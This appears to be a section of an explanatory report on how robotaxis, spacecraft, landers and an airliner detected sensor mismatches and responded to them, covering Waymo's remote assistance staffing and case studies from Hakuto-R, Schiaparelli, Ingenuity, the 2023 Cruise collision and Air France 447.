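According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it could not cross, and slow down without stopping. A more sensitive monitor would not have solved this problem, because the car had already detected the flood but responded too weakly.

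A monitor could detect a closed lane from a broken expectation only if it predicted something about the surroundings as well as the car's own movement. For example, it could predict how many other vehicles should be in the lane at that time of day. An empty lane beside a traffic jam would then be a surprise even if the software had not recognized any cones.

As part of the June remedy, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones higher priority, and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter one. The cars also now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a good response to an uncertain detection because a false alarm causes little delay, and if the detection is correct, the car or a remote worker has more time to act, but it doesn't help if the software fails to detect a possible zone.

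### How many people are available to help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) locates them in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The workers advise the cars but do not steer them. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

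On an ordinary day, 70 people may be more than enough to answer the fleet's requests. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute on average. Even if every ride led to one 30-second request, 20 people could in principle keep up. But if all 3,000 cars sent a 30-second request at once, 70 people would need more than 21 minutes to answer them all.

The actual number of requests is not public. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote operations in February 2026, and all seven responded, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The news site techyes (2026) reports that Markey criticized the companies' refusal to disclose how often remote workers intervene. Without that number, we can't calculate how busy the 70 people are or how large a surge they could handle.

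The data on response times are also incomplete. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that Waymo gave Markey a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. These figures cover only the signal's travel time, not the wait for a free worker or the time that worker needs to understand the scene. The five-minute wait in the queue example is 1,200 times as long as the 250-millisecond delay.

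Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve most requests themselves before a person responds, so a count of requests would overstate how often the cars needed a person. But counting only the requests that people answered would leave out every case in which a car waited, held up traffic and then carried on alone. An operator should publish both counts, along with the longest waits.

Counts from different companies may not be comparable either, because remote assistance can mean different things. Tesla told Markey that its remote workers occasionally take the controls and drive a car at up to 10 mph, while Waymo's can only prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph.

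The number of answers does not measure their quality. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) says that a federal investigation of an accident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The problem has no simple solution, because a car that rejects advice too readily could stay stopped in a junction while a person who can see that the way is clear tries to send it on. Smith considered this as a possible explanation for the jams in San Francisco.

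### Counts of disengagements

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. For years, the California DMV published annual disengagement counts from companies testing on the state's public roads. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in about 629,000 miles in 2020 and 292 in about 2.3 million miles in 2021. The rate rose from one per 30,000 miles to one per 8,000.

This does not show that the cars got worse. A company can raise its takeover rate by testing on busier streets or telling its drivers to take over earlier, and can lower it by driving many easy miles. Companies also had some discretion over which takeovers they reported, because California's definition covered technical failures and safety takeovers but not every routine switch to manual control.

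The counts are even less informative about a driverless service, because there is no test driver to take over and advice from a remote worker does not count as a takeover. The seven driverless cars that entered closed lanes in May therefore could not have added a disengagement of this kind to the record.

### Spacecraft that stop and wait

Spacecraft operators have long used a fallback called safe mode, which, like other fallbacks, doesn't require diagnosing the problem first. When onboard software detects a sign of trouble, such as a low battery, a dangerous temperature, the wrong orientation or a computer reset, it switches off nonessential equipment, points any solar panels toward the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth.

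NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded by compressing images and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The probe switched to its backup computer, and controllers lost contact for 81 minutes. Engineers traced the overload to a timing flaw in the commands they had sent. A radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach the probe, so engineers had to wait about nine hours for a response to each command. The probe returned to its planned observations on 7 July.

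Recovery can take much longer. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode on 26 August 2009, after its computer restarted for the fourth time that year. Engineers kept it in safe mode for more than three months while they investigated and prepared a software change. Mission planners therefore have to allow for delays ranging from days to months, though two cases are too few to give an average.

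A robotaxi waiting for help has less time than a spacecraft and gets less attention. A spacecraft in a stable orbit can usually keep moving without endangering anyone, and a team of engineers can spend days on its problem. A car stopped in a junction blocks traffic within seconds, and its remote worker may have dozens of other cars to look after.

Spacecraft cannot use safe mode during some manoeuvres either. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes and a radio signal took about eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the rover was on the ground before controllers could receive the first signal from its descent. If it had switched off its equipment and waited for advice, it would have crashed. Robotic landers on the Moon also cannot pause a descent while people work out why two sensors disagree.

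Engineers therefore change how spacecraft respond to faults during critical periods. For the Pluto flyby, they put New Horizons into an "encounter mode". If a fault occurred, the software would recover as well as it could and rejoin the planned sequence instead of entering safe mode. The probe would have been safe waiting for help, but it would have flown past Pluto without completing its observations.

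### Misses that leave no entry

A fleet's records are good evidence that a particular failure can happen but weak evidence of how often it does. The operator usually decides what to publish, and a log of alarms leaves out any hazard that a car missed without raising an alarm. A fleet with a poor monitor can therefore look healthier in such a log than one with a good monitor.

Crash statistics do not fill this gap. Rivers mentions Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is a better measure of harm than a count of requests, but it does not register a car driving through an empty construction zone, although the same mistake could hit a worker on another night.

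One remedy is to check a random sample of ordinary driving, whether or not the cars raised an alarm. If reviewers watch 3,000 randomly chosen junction crossings and find no missed hazards, the true miss rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). For a fleet that makes a million crossings a week, that is up to 1,000 misses a week. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to watch about 300,000 crossings without finding a miss, so random checks are practical for common misses but not for rare ones.

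Another way to estimate how many events were missed is to compare the company's list with one from another source. Suppose the company finds 20 entries into closed lanes, the police report 10, and five are on both lists. The company has found half of the events that the police reported. If it found half of all events, the true total is about 40, although the two lists together contain only 25. This works only if the lists are independent. If the company learns of many incidents from the police or from viral videos, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Both lists may also miss the same events, such as a car that enters a closed lane at night when no workers are there to see it.

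## Accident investigations: surprises that were missed or misread

An accident investigation can reconstruct a few seconds, including what the software calculated at each moment, in far more detail than a fleet's records usually allow. Investigators have done this for a Moon lander, a Mars lander, a Mars helicopter, a robotaxi and an airliner. In all five cases, the software detected a mismatch, and the mistakes came afterwards, in explaining it or responding to it.

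### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

Hakuto-R Mission 1, a Japanese company's first lunar lander, began its descent about 100 km above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The software added up acceleration and rotation readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU) to estimate how far the lander had descended, and a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reports that the two altitude estimates agreed during the first part of the descent, and the software expected them to keep agreeing.

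Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km, and the rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in altitude. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software had a filter that rejected any altitude reading too far from the software's own estimate, to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. The filter treated the jump as a sensor fault, and from then on the software ignored the rangefinder and relied on its estimate.

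That estimate reached zero at about the scheduled landing time. The lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, exactly as it should have been at touchdown, but it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending at this speed until it ran out of fuel. At 1 m/s, it would have needed 83 minutes to reach the ground. Instead it fell, and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s. (A fall from 5 km in lunar gravity takes about 79 seconds and ends at 127 m/s.)

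The crater rim accounts for only about 3 km of the 5 km error, and the company's statement does not explain the rest. An IMU estimate drifts when nothing corrects it, so some of the error may have built up after the software stopped using the rangefinder.

The filter was a gate, like those in many tracking systems, so a larger gap between the sensor reading and the prediction counted as a stronger reason to reject the sensor. If altitude errors were normally about 100 m, a 3 km jump would be 30 standard deviations, well past any sensible limit. But the gap was equally strong evidence that the prediction was wrong. The IMU tracked the lander's height above a fixed level, while the rangefinder measured its distance to the ground below. The two change together only over level ground, so elsewhere the software needs a map to compare them.

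Later readings could have corrected the mistake. Mehta (2023), in *Moon Monday #129*, presumes that the software kept rejecting the higher altitudes because it had already classed the rangefinder as failed. As the lander descended, those readings should have fallen smoothly along with the estimate while staying well above it. Many faults produce a different pattern, such as one repeated number from a stuck sensor or erratic jumps from a noisy one. A rule that readmitted the sensor after a run of consistent readings might have saved the lander, although a rangefinder with a constant offset would also pass.

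### A late change of landing site

The filter made more sense for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters. The company moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the critical design review of February 2021, the check of a detailed design before it is built. Mehta reports that the company chose the final site a month before the launch in December 2022, while Pultarova (2023), in *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, puts the change several months before the launch. The chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the company wanted to get more out of the mission for itself and its customers.

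The new site changed the most likely explanation for a sudden jump in altitude, but the filter's rule stayed the same. Suppose a rangefinder fails in one landing in 100, and an unmapped 3 km drop turns up in one landing in 10,000 on the plain. A 3 km jump on the plain is then up to 100 times as likely to come from a failed sensor as from a real drop. On the way into Atlas, the drop is certain, so the same jump is at least 100 times as likely to come from the drop as from a failed sensor.

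Engineers had simulated many landings before the launch, but ispace concluded that these simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the route. Mehta reports that the extensive testing was for the earlier site. More simulated landings on the plain would not have helped, because they could have tested the filter against many sensor failures without ever testing how it handled a working sensor passing over a 3 km cliff.

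The US engineering organisation Draper developed the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame on his company's behalf because it had set the requirements. The worry about sensor failure was reasonable, since the company traced the June 2025 crash of its second lander to the rangefinder, which returned valid readings too late for the lander to slow down.

### Schiaparelli's altitude below the ground

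The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli encountered a similar contradiction above Mars on 19 October 2016. Its software accepted the sensor's reading instead of rejecting it, but the lander also crashed.

The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander then swung faster than the engineers' parachute model had predicted, and its rotation exceeded the range that its IMU could measure (saturation). According to the inquiry board's timeline, reproduced by West East Space, while the IMU signalled saturation, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. Adding up a constant rate left the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated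 that the lander was nearly upside down.

The signal lasted about a second, but the engineers had expected it to last 15 milliseconds. At the same rate, a 15-millisecond signal would have caused an error of only about 2.5 degrees.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. About a minute after the parachute opened, the radar switched on and began to measure the distance to the ground correctly. To turn a radar distance into an altitude, the software used

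altitude = distance × cos(angle from vertical).

For a beam that points straight down, the angle is 0 and the cosine is 1. An orientation error of 165 degrees made the cosine −0.97, so a correct distance of 5 km became an altitude of −4.8 km.

The software had a consistency check that compared changes in speed and altitude from the radar with those from the IMU. The check failed for more than five seconds, and the software then used the radar anyway, because its designers had reasoned, correctly, that landing without radar was impossible. The radar was working, but the software never checked its estimate of the orientation and had no rule to reject an altitude below the ground.

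The lander therefore released its parachute early. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The software was supposed to stop them once the lander's combined energy from speed and altitude was low enough. The altitude estimate was so far below zero that it made the total negative, so the software switched the thrusters off as soon as it could. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at 150 m/s.

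Hakuto-R's software discarded readings from a working sensor, while Schiaparelli's combined readings from a working sensor with a wrong estimate. Always trusting the sensor, or always trusting the estimate, would have saved at most one of the landers.

### Ingenuity's wrong time stamps

NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, survived a mistake of this kind during its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021. Its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes the flight in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

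Ingenuity estimated its motion with an inertial measurement unit (IMU) and corrected the estimate with a camera that photographed the ground 30 times a second. For each image, the software used the time stamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear, then compared the prediction with the image. It treated any difference as an error in the helicopter's estimated position, speed or orientation.

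About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one image, and every later image arrived with the wrong time stamp. The software therefore compared its prediction of what the camera should see at one moment with a picture taken at another. NASA does not give the size of the timing error, but if it was one frame, a helicopter flying at 4 m/s would have moved 13 cm in that time. The software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter rocked back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees.

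Ingenuity still landed safely, within about 5 m of its target. Engineers had designed the controller to stay stable despite large errors, including errors in timing. The software also stopped using the camera during the final descent, and the rocking stopped immediately. Ignoring a sensor was the right response here, although it caused the crash of Hakuto-R. NASA had chosen to ignore the camera for a different reason, to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground. Doing so was also less risky than in Hakuto-R's case because Ingenuity relied on the IMU alone only for the last moments of the flight.

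### The Cruise collision

A robotaxi run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise detected a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and then chose the wrong fallback. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the event, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator.

A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's software had not predicted that she or the Nissan would enter its lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi would have had to request braking by then to avoid hitting her. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

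The software then made an avoidable error in locating the impact, which it did using the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. The car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software concluded that the impact was on the side of the car when it was actually at the front.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) with the woman underneath.

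A simple check triggered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, when the difference between one rear wheel's motion and that of the other three became large enough. The car took another three seconds to come to rest. The check did not have to identify the cause, because stopping was right whether the problem was a faulty wheel or a person under the car. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them.

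Pulling over is meant to move a damaged car out of traffic, which is sensible if the software has correctly identified what the car hit and where. If the software might be wrong, moving is the more dangerous mistake, because the car may drag someone after a frontal impact, whereas staying still after a harmless side impact only blocks a lane. Suppose one in 100 impacts that the software classifies as side impacts leaves a person under the car. A rule to stay still would block a lane unnecessarily 99 times for each person it protected, which seems justified. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

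The car began to move again 1.83 seconds after the impact, so remote staff had no time to intervene. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the staff saw. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

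### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 began when the software correctly stopped relying on its speed sensors. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people on board died. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) describes the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The plane measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air, and the three measurements should have agreed. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The software detected that the speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control mode with fewer protections, although the plane was still flying normally.

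The software could recognize the effects of iced probes, but it did not give the pilots a clear message about them. The messages on their screen instead reported consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. They also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the plane climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other pilot said they had lost the speeds. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection, when the speed on the left-hand display had been correct again for about 15 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot kept raising it.

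The stall warning became misleading. It sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the plane was deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid and the warning started again. An altitude alert had also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the BEA says the crew may never have identified the stall warning amid the noise.

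The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Neither of his colleagues could explain the problem to him, and the plane hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned.

The pilots had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, several times the 7 seconds that many driving experiments allow. More time does not help much if the people taking over misunderstand their task. A message such as "Airspeeds disagree: hold pitch and thrust" would have given the pilots a safe action and the symptom they needed to investigate.

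### Detection, diagnosis and response

The table separates the two checks in the Cruise car, and the software from the crew on flight 447.

| Case | Mismatch detected? | Cause assigned rightly? | Response suited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakuto-R | Yes | No, the rangefinder was working | No, the software ignored it |
| Schiaparelli | Yes | No, the orientation was wrong | No, the software kept using it |
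| Ingenuity | Yes | No, the time stamps were wrong | Not until the final descent |
| Cruise: impact | Yes | No, the impact was frontal | No, the car pulled over |
| Cruise: wheel speeds | Yes, but late | The check did not need a cause | Yes, the car stopped |
| Flight 447: software | Yes | Largely | Only in part, because the crew got no clear explanation |
| Flight 447: crew | Lost speeds yes, stall no | No | No, the pilot kept raising the nose |

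A more sensitive monitor would have made little difference in most of these cases. An earlier alarm from the wheel-speed check could have shortened the dragging, but a faster filter on Hakuto-R would still have rejected the rangefinder's readings. In Waymo's closed-lane incidents, by contrast, recognition was at least part of the problem.

The software on Hakuto-R, Schiaparelli and Ingenuity made the same kind of error. It compared a measurement with a prediction that relied on an unchecked assumption about the shape of the ground (Hakuto-R), the lander's orientation (Schiaparelli) or the time on an image (Ingenuity), then attributed the residual to something else. A filter like Hakuto-R's allows for only one of the five explanations for the warehouse robot's short drive, a faulty sensor.

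### Evidence that could have separated the causes

A second independent sensor is the usual remedy, but it has to measure the quantity in doubt. For Hakuto-R, a second rangefinder would have shown the same 3 km jump, making a broken instrument a much less likely explanation. A map of the terrain along the route would have been even better, because it would have predicted the jump.

Schiaparelli's software needed another source for the lander's orientation. A second radar would not have saved the lander, because the first one was working. An IMU also senses the parachute's pull, which acts upward in steady descent and would have contradicted the estimate that the lander was upside down. Even a rule that a lander under its parachute cannot be several kilometres below ground would have exposed the error. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the investigators thought the craft could still have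 landed safely with other checks in place.

Counting Ingenuity's images would have revealed that one was missing. The residuals might also have contained a clue, because a wrong time stamp shifts the expected view in proportion to the helicopter's speed, so the error should shrink in a steady hover. A brief hover would therefore be a useful test, provided the helicopter is not already rocking too much to hold still.

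Flight 447 had three speed sensors, but they were all exposed to the same ice. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. If ice blocks all three at once on one flight in 10,000, they fail together 100,000 times as often. A different kind of sensor would have helped more than several of the same kind. A real drop from 275 to 60 knots within five seconds would require a deceleration of more than 2 g, which the plane's inertial sensors would have measured.

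Better evidence helps only if there is time to act on it. The Cruise car paused for less than a tenth of a second, but it could have stayed still while the software or a person examined the camera images. A lander cannot wait, so its engineers have to provide the evidence in advance by storing a map or simulating the actual route.

### What a collection of accidents leaves out

Four of these five cases are well documented because they ended badly, so they are little evidence of how often each rule works. Suppose 1,000 landers use a filter like the one on Hakuto-R. In 20 of them the rangefinder produces wild readings that would cause a crash without the filter, and in one the ground drops sharply. The filter prevents 20 crashes and causes one. Accident investigators would see only the crash it caused, and might make the bad mistake of recommending its removal.

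A successful landing can also hide faults. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said that if the saturation had not occurred and Schiaparelli had landed, engineers would probably not have found its other weaknesses. They might then have carried those weaknesses into a later mission.

The investigations also differ in independence. An external board examined Schiaparelli, and a public agency investigated flight 447. The account of Hakuto-R comes from the company that built it. Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis and supplied the data, and the public version leaves out many technical passages as confidential. Outsiders cannot check the last two accounts as thoroughly, though that does not mean their main findings are wrong.

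The BEA reduced the selection problem by comparing flight 447 with other flights on which the airspeed readings had failed during cruise. Those crews did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and nearly all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Since other crews made the same omissions, these cannot by themselves explain the crash. The long climb and continued nose-up commands therefore matter more to the explanation than they would if we had only the accident record.
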